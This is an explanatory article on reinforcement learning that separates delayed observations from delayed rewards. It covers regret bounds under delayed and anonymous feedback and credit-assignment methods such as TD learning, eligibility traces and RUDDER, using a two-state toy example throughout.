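# Delayed rewards and delayed observations in reinforcement learning: two different problems

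## States, rewards and the three things that can arrive late

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to make robots walk, play video games at master level and control the shape of the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

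In the textbook version of this exchange, the agent sees its situation, acts and gets its reward without delay. In physical systems, sensors take time to produce a reading, networks take time to carry it, and motors respond late. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) cites work on a real robot in which the two main obstacles to learning were delay and the choice of what should count as an action.

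### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory rests on the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the number the agent earns for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one.

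At each time step $t$, the agent sees the state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$. The environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ according to the transition probabilities $P$.

"Markov" means that the next state may depend on the present state and action, but on nothing earlier. This is mainly a requirement on how we describe the world. A photograph of a ball in flight does not have the Markov property because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and an earlier photograph would help. If the description also includes the ball's velocity, the earlier photograph is no longer useful.

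A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of choosing each action. An agent looking for a good policy does not compare single rewards, since an action that pays little now may lead somewhere better. It compares returns. The return from step $t$ is the sum of all rewards from then on, with each further step of waiting costing one more factor of $\gamma$:

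$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the discount with an example. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that ends a task is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the discounted sum stays finite even when the task never ends. Other tasks come in episodes, such as single games of chess, which end and then start again.

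A standard theorem states that every MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. This matters for any problem with delay because the theorem applies only to agents that observe $s_t$. Such an agent can't increase its expected return by remembering how it got there.

### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows $\pi$ from then on, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. The return has a simple recursive form, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$: what the agent gets from now on is what it gets now, plus the discounted rest. Averaging both sides over the agent's choices and the world's moves gives the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

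$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

There is one such equation for each state, so a world with $n$ states gives $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. For the best possible policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Anyone who knows $P$ and $r$ can solve this by starting with any guess for the values, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the one correct answer.

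A learning agent usually does not know $P$ and $r$, so it has to estimate values from experience. Many methods use the values of actions instead of states. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ thereafter. An agent with a good table of these values for the best policy can act well without a model of the world, by looking up the current state and picking the action with the largest value.

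### A world with two sides

A small MDP illustrates these definitions. It has two states, left and right. At each step, the state switches with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does. The agent names a side and earns a reward of 1 if that side matches the current state, and 0 otherwise.

The world stays on one side for ten steps on average before it flips, and in the long run it spends half its time on each side. An agent that sees the present state names it and earns 1 at every step. A blind guesser, who learns nothing about the world while playing, earns 0.5 per step on average, whether it tosses a coin, alternates or always says "left", because any such rule matches the world half the time.

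Take $\gamma = 0.9$. For the agent that sees the state, the Bellman equation for the left side reads

$$V^*(\text{left}) = 1 + 0.9\,\big[\,0.9\,V^*(\text{left}) + 0.1\,V^*(\text{right})\big]$$

The two states are symmetric, so they have the same value, and the equation reduces to $V^* = 1 + 0.9\,V^*$, which gives $V^* = 10$. Value iteration starting from 0 converges to the same answer, giving 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and 9.95 after fifty rounds. When the world is on the left, the action value of naming left is 10 and that of naming right is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. They differ by the one point lost at that step, because a wrong answer doesn't affect later rewards.

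The policy "always say left" better illustrates why value belongs to a state. Solving its two Bellman equations gives a value of 6.79 when the world starts on the left and 3.21 when it starts on the right. The policy is the same in both cases and uses no observations, but it does better from the left because the world tends to stay on the same side for a while. The two values average 5, which is the blind guesser's 0.5 per step, discounted and summed.

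The two-sided world is easier than most in one respect. The agent's answers never change the state, so the agent never has to give up reward now for a better position later, as it would in a maze or a chess game. The only difficulty is knowing which side it is on.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Often an agent sees something related to the state but not the state itself. For example, a robot in a maze may face a door that looks just like several others. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models such cases. The world still moves from state to state as before, but the agent receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the state. Murphy treats the MDP as the special case in which the observation fully identifies the state.

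Since one observation may fit many states, the agent has to combine it with what came before. The belief is the probability distribution over the present state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability that the belief at step $t$ assigns to state $s$, and $O(o \mid s)$ for the chance of observing $o$ in state $s$. Bayes' rule then updates the belief as follows, where the sign $\propto$ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1:

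$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum on the right advances the old belief by one state transition, and the factor in front corrects the result using the new observation.

Suppose the agent in the two-sided world has a poor sensor, which reports the correct side 80% of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. A first reading of left raises its belief in left to 0.8. Allowing for the 0.1 probability that the world then flips lowers the belief to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. A second reading of left raises it to 0.92. The agent's best action is to name the likelier side, which gives an expected reward of 0.92 at that step.

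*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) reduces a POMDP to a fully observed MDP whose states are the beliefs. The reward for an action in a belief is the average $\sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$, and the Bayes update gives the transitions. The theory of MDPs can therefore handle partial observability in principle, but in practice partial observability adds a lot of computation. Even the two-sided world has infinitely many beliefs, one for each number between 0 and 1, and Murphy says that computing beliefs and best policies exactly is "wildly intractable" in general.

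### Three delays

So far each signal, complete or noisy, has belonged to the present step. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003), a short article in control theory, gives the standard list of ways this can fail: delays of observation, of action and of cost.

Observation delay means that the agent learns each state some steps after it occurs. With a delay of $k$ steps, the agent receives $s_{t-k}$ at step $t$ instead of $s_t$. A driver who picks a route from a traffic map several minutes old has the same problem, because traffic may have changed even if the map was accurate when it was made.

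With an action delay, the agent sees the current state, but its action takes effect only $k$ steps later. The next state $s_{t+1}$ therefore follows the probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-k})$. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, the temperature of the water coming out now depends on where the tap was set some seconds ago. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, point out that the usual MDP assumes actions are executed immediately, which is often unrealistic in robotic manipulation, cloud computing and finance.

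The third delay is in the reward. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is fixed at step $t$, but the agent receives it only at step $t+k$. For example, a driver's speed on the day determines the size of a speeding fine, but the fine arrives by post two weeks later. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht call this cost delay, since control theorists tend to count costs rather than rewards, and Liotet calls it reward-collection delay.

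The three delays can occur together, and their length can be constant or random. In the experiments Liotet surveys, the constant delays range from one step in simulated driving to 63 steps in the control of fluid flows.

*Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) credits Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht with the first discussion of delayed MDPs, but Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier treatment of constant delay by Dimitri Bertsekas from 1987. Sintes and colleagues still use the three-way list, updating only the notation.

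Alves Neto counts delayed feedback as a structured form of partial observability. This description fits delayed states, because the agent has to act without seeing $s_t$. Liotet notes, however, that in an ordinary POMDP the agent usually never learns what the past states were, whereas under observation delay it eventually learns them exactly.

### The same world, five steps late

In the two-sided world, an immediate reward reveals the state even when the observation of the state is delayed. If the agent says "left" and immediately sees that it earned 0, it knows that the world was on the right at that step. Liotet, following Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, makes this point for observation delay in general. Sintes and colleagues note that the 2003 analysis assumes that costs arrive later than observations, which prevents them from revealing the state early. The blind guesser above similarly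 earns 0.5 only if it doesn't see its score while it plays.

Consider two versions of the game. In the first, the agent sees the side at once, but the reward for each step arrives five steps later. In the second, the agent sees the side five steps late, and the reward for each step arrives with that step's side, so it can't reveal the side early. The measure in both is the average reward per step over a long run, so the first few steps, before any late signal arrives, don't matter. Both agents eventually receive every state and every reward, in the right order and without error. Does it matter whether the late signal is the reward or the state?

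## Two meanings of "delayed reward"

The game with the late reward is easier to settle, but researchers use "delayed reward" for two different problems. Liotet distinguishes them by how the task's designer defined the reward.

In chess it is hard to say what a single move is worth, so a designer can give a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and nothing along the way. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero on most steps and comes at rare events, often only at the end of an episode. The speeding fine, an example of reward-collection delay, differs because each step has its own well-defined reward.

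In an MDP, a sparse reward still arrives on time. In a game that rewards only a win, the reward function assigns 0 to each earlier move and 1 to the winning one, and the agent receives each value right after the move. But the evidence about whether an earlier move was good comes late.

Liotet notes that sparse rewards usually make exploration hard, since an agent can act for a long time without reaching a rewarded event. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, ran their experiments in such an environment, a row of up to 30 states where only the right-most state gives a reward. The agent starts at the left end and has as many moves as there are states. In the longest row, a move to the right fails one time in 30 and sends the agent one state back. An agent that chose left or right with equal probability at each step would reach the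 far end in fewer than one episode in 500 million. Until then, it would receive a reward of zero at every step, without delay.

### Why a late reward leaves the best policy unchanged

A late reward can arrive with the number of the step it belongs to, as in *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025). There, each step is a round in which the agent sees the current context and chooses an action, and the environment draws a random delay without revealing it.

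The agent still sees the state on time, which is all it needs for acting. The only open question is whether late payment changes which policy is best. If the reward for step $t$ arrives $k$ steps later, and the agent discounts it at the moment of arrival, the return is

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t+k}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;=\; \gamma^k \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

Every policy's return shrinks by the same factor $\gamma^k$, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht base their results on the idea that a cost can be collected at a different step from the one that caused it, if it is discounted properly.

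In the two-sided world with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards five steps late, the factor is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The value of naming the side one sees drops from 10 to 5.90. The value of "always say left" drops from 6.79 to 4.01 when the world starts on the left, and from 3.21 to 1.90 when it starts on the right. The average reward per step doesn't change, because it involves no discounting. An agent that names the side it sees still earns 1 at every step, but receives each reward five steps later.

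How rewards are discounted matters when the delay depends on the action. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and one action gives a reward of 1 after two steps while another gives 1.1 after ten. Discounting at arrival makes them worth 0.81 and 0.38, so the agent should take the first. Discounting from the step at which the agent earned the reward leaves them at 1 and 1.1, so it should take the second. These are two different tasks. Discounting at arrival is right if waiting makes the reward less valuable, and discounting from the earning step is right if the delay only affects when the reward is recorded.

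### What a late reward costs

Delayed rewards don't hurt an agent that knows the rules, but one that is still learning keeps acting on bad guesses for longer. Suppose the agent in the two-sided world sees the side but doesn't know which answer earns the reward there. It picks a first answer for each side at random and sticks to it until a reward for that side arrives. With immediate rewards, it loses at most one point per side, or 2 in all. With rewards five steps late, it can repeat a wrong answer six times on each side before the first 0 comes back, so it can lose up to 12. On average it loses about 4.8 points instead of 1. After that it earns 1 per step for the rest of the game.

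Researchers measure this loss as regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that the same information allows. Much of the theory concerns the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and $K$ actions, or arms. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses a general version in which the agent sees any information about the current round before it chooses, and later gets the result of its choice with a time stamp.

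In a stochastic bandit, each arm draws its rewards independently from a fixed distribution. Joulani and colleagues keep a queue of arrived results for each arm and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the queues. If the ordinary algorithm selects an arm whose queue is empty, the agent plays that arm until a result for it arrives. This works because, with a fixed distribution, one result from an arm is as good as another, whatever order they come in. The expected regret after $n$ rounds satisfies

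$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{base}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G^*_{i,n}]$$

The first term on the right is the regret of the ordinary algorithm without delay. $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the average rewards of the best arm and arm $i$, and $G^*_{i,n}$ is the largest number of results for arm $i$ that were outstanding at any one time. If no result is more than five steps late, $G^*_{i,n}$ is at most 5. With two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.1, the delay then adds at most 0.5 to the regret, however long the run is.

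An additive penalty is small only if the run is long compared with the delay. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies a recommender system that computes its main reward from 60 days of a user's engagement with an item. The system learns nothing from that reward until the 60 days are up, however many recommendations it makes in the meantime. The paper proposes using earlier, partial signals, which can resolve most of the uncertainty well before day 60.

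The adversarial bandit is harder because the rewards may follow any sequence, including one that an opponent designed to be difficult. Results are no longer interchangeable, so the queues don't work. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of an ordinary algorithm, each of which makes one choice and then waits for its result while the others take their turns. A constant delay of $k$ steps requires $k+1$ copies, each learning from only $1/(k+1)$ of the rounds. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{n}$, the combined regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{k+1}$, about 2.4 for a delay of five. Because the delay multiplies the regret, the extra regret keeps growing with the length of the run. Joulani and colleagues had a matching lower bound only for the case in which the agent learns the reward every arm would have given, so they left open whether a better bandit algorithm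 could avoid the factor.

### Whole episodes that come back late

In a full MDP, the learning algorithm can receive the states late as well as the rewards, even if the agent sees the current state whenever it acts. Howson and colleagues consider a wearable device that runs a policy locally while a separate machine does the heavy computation needed to improve it. In their model, the states, actions and rewards of episode $k$ reach the learning algorithm only $\tau_k$ episodes later. The agent still applies its policy to the current state throughout each episode, but the policy does not yet reflect data from the most recent episodes.

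The bandit queues fail here because sorting results by state and action requires the late record. Howson and colleagues either update the policy as soon as a record arrives or wait until enough new records have come in. The waiting version's regret is roughly a constant times that of the underlying algorithm, plus a term proportional to $H^2 S A\, \mathbb{E}[\tau]$. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is the average delay. The delay term doesn't grow in proportion to the number of episodes. For one standard algorithm, they prove that it shrinks to $HSA\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ if only the rewards are late. They attribute this to average rewards being easier to learn than transition probabilities.

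The experiments on the 30-state row used average delays of up to 500 episodes, with four different delay distributions. Final regret grew linearly with the average delay for both versions, as the theory predicts. Updating immediately gave the lowest regret, though the waiting version came close when it updated often.

As with bandits, the penalty is worse if the costs can change arbitrarily between episodes. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) allows both the costs and the record of visited states to arrive late. When the agent learns only the costs along its own path, the regret bound grows as $(K+D)^{2/3}$, where $K$ is now the number of episodes and $D$ is the sum of all the delays. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) improves this to $\sqrt{K+D}$.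 In its setting, the agent sees its current state at every step and the full path at the end of the episode, and only the costs are late. Jin and colleagues note that late observation of the current state poses different challenges.

*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest bounds, again with present states visible and costs late. The regret is of order $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D}$, against a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{SAK} + H\sqrt{D}$. The two differ only in their dependence on the episode length $H$. If every episode's costs arrive $d$ episodes late, then $D = dK$ and delay unavoidably adds regret of order $H\sqrt{dK}$. So in adversarial MDPs the regret added by delay does keep growing with the number of episodes, although it isn't multiplied by the number of states and actions.

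Kulkarni and colleagues also use delay on purpose. To improve a policy, the learner has to estimate how often that policy visits each state. Data from old episodes is unreliable for this because different policies produced it, and freezing the policy to gather fresh data slows learning. Their algorithm evaluates the policy of episode $k$ with data from later episodes while it keeps updating, as though the feedback were late. The self-imposed delay adds no more regret than the unavoidable estimation errors do. This let them settle a question open since 2020, whether regret without delayed feedback has to grow with $S$ or only with $\sqrt{S}$.

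### Rewards that arrive without a label

All of these results rely on knowing which step or episode a late reward belongs to, and under anonymous delay the agent isn't told. If the delay is constant and the agent knows its length, it can count back to the right step, but varying delays can make this impossible. For example, each reward in the two-sided world might arrive either three or seven steps late, at random. If the world was on the left at steps 13 and 17, and the agent said "left" the first time and "right" the second, both rewards could arrive at step 20, where the agent sees only their sum. Exactly one of the two answers earns a reward of 1, so the sum is 1 either way and the agent learns nothing about which answer was right.

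Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied this case for stochastic bandits. At the end of each round the agent sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived in that round. Because the agent chooses its own actions, it can play one arm many times in a row to estimate that arm's average reward. In a passive learning setting, they write, working out which arm earned what "would be hopeless". If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and is at most $d$ rounds late, rewards that arrive from earlier plays or after the run ends change the total by at most $d$, so the average over $n$ plays is off by at most $d/n$. With a delay of up to 10 rounds and a run of 1,000 plays, the error is at most 0.01.

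Their algorithm plays the arms in such runs and drops an arm once its average reward is clearly too low. If the agent knows the average delay and the delays have a moderate upper limit, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ over $T$ rounds with $K$ arms. This matches the guarantee for labelled rewards. In simulations over 250,000 rounds with two arms that paid 0.5 and 0.6 on average, the queue algorithm had lower regret, but the ratio between the two algorithms' regrets settled at a constant.

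*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019) lets the reward for a single choice arrive in pieces over up to $d$ rounds. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) extends this to MDPs, where playing one action many times in a row no longer works because the agent can't keep the world in one state. At each step, the agent sees its current state and a separate sum of arriving rewards for each past state. In one example, a shop knows how much a customer spent on computers but not which of several advertisements led to the purchase. The algorithm fixes one action per state for a long stretch, so that each state's sum contains almost only rewards for that action. The delay again adds a separate term to the regret, and this term grows only logarithmically with time. The algorithm needs an upper bound on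 the spillover, and the guarantee fails if that bound is too low.

The method fails with a single sum for all states because the total mixes rewards from many states and actions. One could still hold each policy fixed for a long time and record its average reward, but the 30-state row with two actions has about a billion policies.

Liotet treats end-of-episode reward, where all the reward arrives as one total on the last step, as a case of anonymous delay. His example is traffic lights, where the effect of one light on congestion at one moment is hard to define but the average travel time is easy to measure at the end. What the agent can learn from such a total depends on whether it saw the states. Suppose an episode of the two-sided game lasts 20 steps, the world is on the left for 13 of them, and the agent says "left" every time and gets a total of 13. An agent that saw the sides can work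 out that "left" earns a reward on the left and not on the right, while an agent that didn't see them knows only that saying "left" 20 times earned 13.

Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, analysed the second situation in general. Their learner sees only the total reward for each episode, not the states and actions that produced it. Its regret grows only with the square root of learning time but exponentially with episode length, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. Algorithms that redistribute an episode's total over its steps therefore depend on observing the sequence of states.

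## Credit assignment: how learners trace a late reward to its cause

An agent that has seen every state of an episode still has to work out which of its actions led to the reward at the end. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, after a 1961 article by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as using a finite amount of experience to learn how much an action influences an outcome.

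An action's influence on an outcome can be written as a function $K(c, a, g)$, where $a$ is the action, $g$ is the outcome or goal, and $c$ is the context in which the agent acted. In an MDP, the current state is enough context, while in a partially observable problem the context is the history of observations and actions. The learner doesn't know $K$, so it estimates it from recorded episodes.

The most common choice for $K$ is the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Another is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. For an agent that answers at random in the two-sided world, the advantage is 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one.

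An agent can act well without assigning credit correctly. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a task in which the first move alone decides whether the agent gets a reward. Every later move is optimal because it can't lower the return, but it doesn't contribute to the success either.

### Twenty answers and one total

Suppose the two-sided game runs in episodes of 20 steps. The agent sees the side at every step and answers at random. Its only reward is the number of right answers, which it receives at the end of the episode.

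To find out what its answer at step 7 was worth, the agent can take the episodes in which the world was on the left at that step and compare the average total after saying "left" with the average total after saying "right". The true difference is 1, but each total also includes the other 19 answers. Each of these is right with probability 0.5, independently of the rest, so it has a variance of 0.25. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{19 \times 0.25} \approx 2.18$ to each total.

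The agent therefore needs about 150 episodes with each answer to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.25. This number grows in proportion to episode length. With 1,000 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 15.8, and the agent needs about 8,000 episodes with each answer for the same precision.

This comparison requires the side at step 7. Without it, the average total is 10 after either answer.

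### Passing value back through time

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end of the episode. After each step it compares the old estimate of an action's value with a slightly better-informed one, made of the reward just received and the estimated value of the next step. The difference is the TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

The learner then moves the old estimate part of the way toward the target, $Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update uses the current state and action, the reward, and the next state and action.

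Under this rule, credit for a late reward moves back one state per episode. Suppose a chain has 20 different states and a reward of 1 after the last, with no discounting, a learning rate of 0.5 and estimates that start at 0. The first episode raises only the last state's value, to 0.5. The second raises the next-to-last state's value to 0.25. The first state's value doesn't change until episode 20, when it rises by $0.5^{20}$, about one millionth. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) states the general result that, with a reward only at the end, this form of TD learning needs a number of episodes proportional to the episode's length before any credit reaches the start.

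Eligibility traces speed this up. The learner keeps a number $e(s,a)$ for every state and action, which rises by 1 at each visit and otherwise decays:

$$e_t(s,a) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s,a) + \mathbb{1}[s = s_t, a = a_t], \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s,a)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for the current pair and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Each TD error now updates every recent pair. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the first step of the chain receives $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$ of the final error in the first episode. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 restores the one-step rule, and setting it to 1 spreads the error over the whole episode.

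Eligibility traces give more credit to recent steps, whether or not those steps caused the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an agent that picks up a key, wanders for hundreds of steps and then opens a door to a reward. The last aimless steps get more credit than picking up the key.

The 20-step total causes a different failure. Suppose the learner's state consists of the side and the step number. At step 20, one-step TD learning correctly values the right answer at 10.5 and the wrong one at 9.5. At step 19, the reward is 0 and the next step's value averages 10 whichever answer the learner gives, so both answers get a value of 10. The same happens at every earlier step, so the learner can improve only its last answer.

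When the final reward depends on the number of right answers so far and the state doesn't include that number, TD learning doesn't work at every step. Adding the running score to the state restores the Markov property, and TD learning then works throughout. TD learning therefore needs a state that includes everything on which future rewards depend.

### Splitting the total over the steps

Another approach replaces the late total with a made-up reward at each step. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, assume that the total $R$ is the sum of per-step rewards that the agent can't see. Several earlier methods recover these rewards directly by least squares, looking for the function $\hat r$ that minimises

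$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

In the two-sided game, $\hat r$ has only four unknown values, one for each combination of side and answer. An episode's total is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the number of times its combination occurred. Four episodes of random play might look like this:

| Episode | World left, said "left" | World left, said "right" | World right, said "left" | World right, said "right" | Total |
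|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

These four equations in four unknowns have only one solution, 1, 0, 0, 1. The regression recovers the immediate reward exactly from four episodes, whereas comparing averages took hundreds. It needs fewer episodes because it accounts for the other 19 answers instead of treating them as noise.

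The regression needs data that include wrong answers as well as right ones. If the agent always named the side it saw, two columns would be empty and the agent would learn nothing about wrong answers. The data must also record the side at every step. With only the agent's answers, the best fit over many episodes is 0.5 for "left" and 0.5 for "right", which gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

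Larger tasks have too many states for a table, so a neural network represents $\hat r$. Lin and colleagues argue that fitting each step separately ignores the order of events. They instead cut each recorded episode in two at a random point and train a network so that its scores for the two pieces add up to the episode's total reward. The reward for a step is then the network's score for the episode up to that step, minus its score up to the previous step.

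### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known method for splitting a return. It uses a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that carries an internal memory along a sequence. The network reads an episode's states and actions in order and predicts the final return at every step. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward.

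In the 20-step game under random play, a perfect predictor starts at 10. Each right answer raises the prediction by 0.5 and each wrong one lowers it by 0.5, so after 13 right and 7 wrong answers it reaches 13, the actual total. These changes serve as the rewards, and both are 0.5 lower than the regression's rewards of 1 and 0. Lin and colleagues prove that adding an amount to the action values leaves the best policy unchanged if that amount depends only on the state.

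Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing reward within an episode does not change the optimal policies, provided the episode's total reward stays the same. An ideal redistribution also makes the expected future reward zero at every step, so the learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward, without passing value back from later steps. With an imperfect predictor, the optimal policies are still the same, but learning is slower.

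They compared RUDDER with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, on 52 Atari games. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO in 23. The gains were largest in four games that they picked out for their late rewards:

| Game | Frames between action and reward | PPO score | RUDDER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
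| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

Each score is an average over three training runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that the network takes extra time to train, performs poorly on extremely long sequences and can create false rewards where its predictions are wrong.

Another problem arises if a late state already contains the running score, because the network can then predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the actions that produced the score. RUDDER avoids this by feeding the network mainly the differences between successive states. In Atari games, the input is the change between frames together with the current frame.

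How well a credit assignment method works depends heavily on the task. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, later reran RUDDER on a watch-repair task in which one decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. RUDDER took 3,327 episodes on average over 20 runs, while Selvakumar's own method took 1,532. Selvakumar's method counts how often each part of the state changes under each action, uses a statistical test to find the parts that the agent controls, and credits only the decisions that changed them. It requires a small state that the agent sees completely.

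*SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, on simulated robot tasks with a single reward at the end of each episode. A small second network scores each step from the spiking network's internal activity, and the method divides the reward among the steps in proportion to these scores. Returns were 723% to 1,781% higher than those of the same kind of network without the method, partly because that baseline learned so little from one reward per episode. Yu and colleagues report that the method beat an agent with ordinary per-step rewards on only one of the four tasks.

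### Rewards that depend on a stretch of history

The 20-step total is an example of a non-Markov reward, one that depends on more than the present state and action. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) studies such rewards in general. The agent sees every state on time, and the state transitions are Markov. Time is divided into intervals of varying length, and the reward for each interval arrives at its end and depends on all the states and actions within it.

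Off-policy learning means learning from episodes that other policies produced, usually earlier versions of the agent's own policy. It saves data, but here it adds a bias. Suppose half the stored episodes of the 20-step game come from a random agent and half from a later agent that is right 90% of the time on the first 19 steps but only 10% on the last. Episodes that end with a wrong answer then average a total of 14.4, against 11.8 for those that end with a right one. A learner that uses only the side and the step number will therefore prefer the wrong answer on the last step.

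Han and colleagues remove the bias by making the value depend on everything that has happened in the current interval:

$$Q^\pi(\tau_{t_i:t+1}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,t_{j+1}-t-1}\, r(\tau_j) \;\Big|\; \tau_{t_i:t+1}\Big]$$

Here $\tau_{t_i:t+1}$ is the sequence of states and actions from the start of interval $i$ up to step $t$, and $r(\tau_j)$ is the reward for interval $j$, which arrives at its last step. They prove that the correct values are the only stable solution of TD learning on this function, whichever policies produced the data.

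The policy can often be simpler than the value function. Han and colleagues assume past-invariance, which means that if one continuation is better than another after some beginning, it is better after every beginning of the same length. This holds whenever the reward is a sum over steps, as in the two-sided game, where a right answer adds 1 however well the agent has done so far. Their policy then uses only the current state and the position in the interval, while the value function still uses the history. They concede that under some unusual reward functions the best policy needs the history too.

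A long sequence is a difficult input for a neural network, so one method splits the value into two parts, $Q = H(\tau_{t_i:t}) + C(s_t, a_t)$, where $H$ covers the history and $C$ covers the current step. Under random play in the 20-step game, $C$ could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $H$ equal to the score so far plus 0.5 for each answer still to come. Only $C$ depends on the present action, so only $C$ affects the policy update, which makes the update less noisy.

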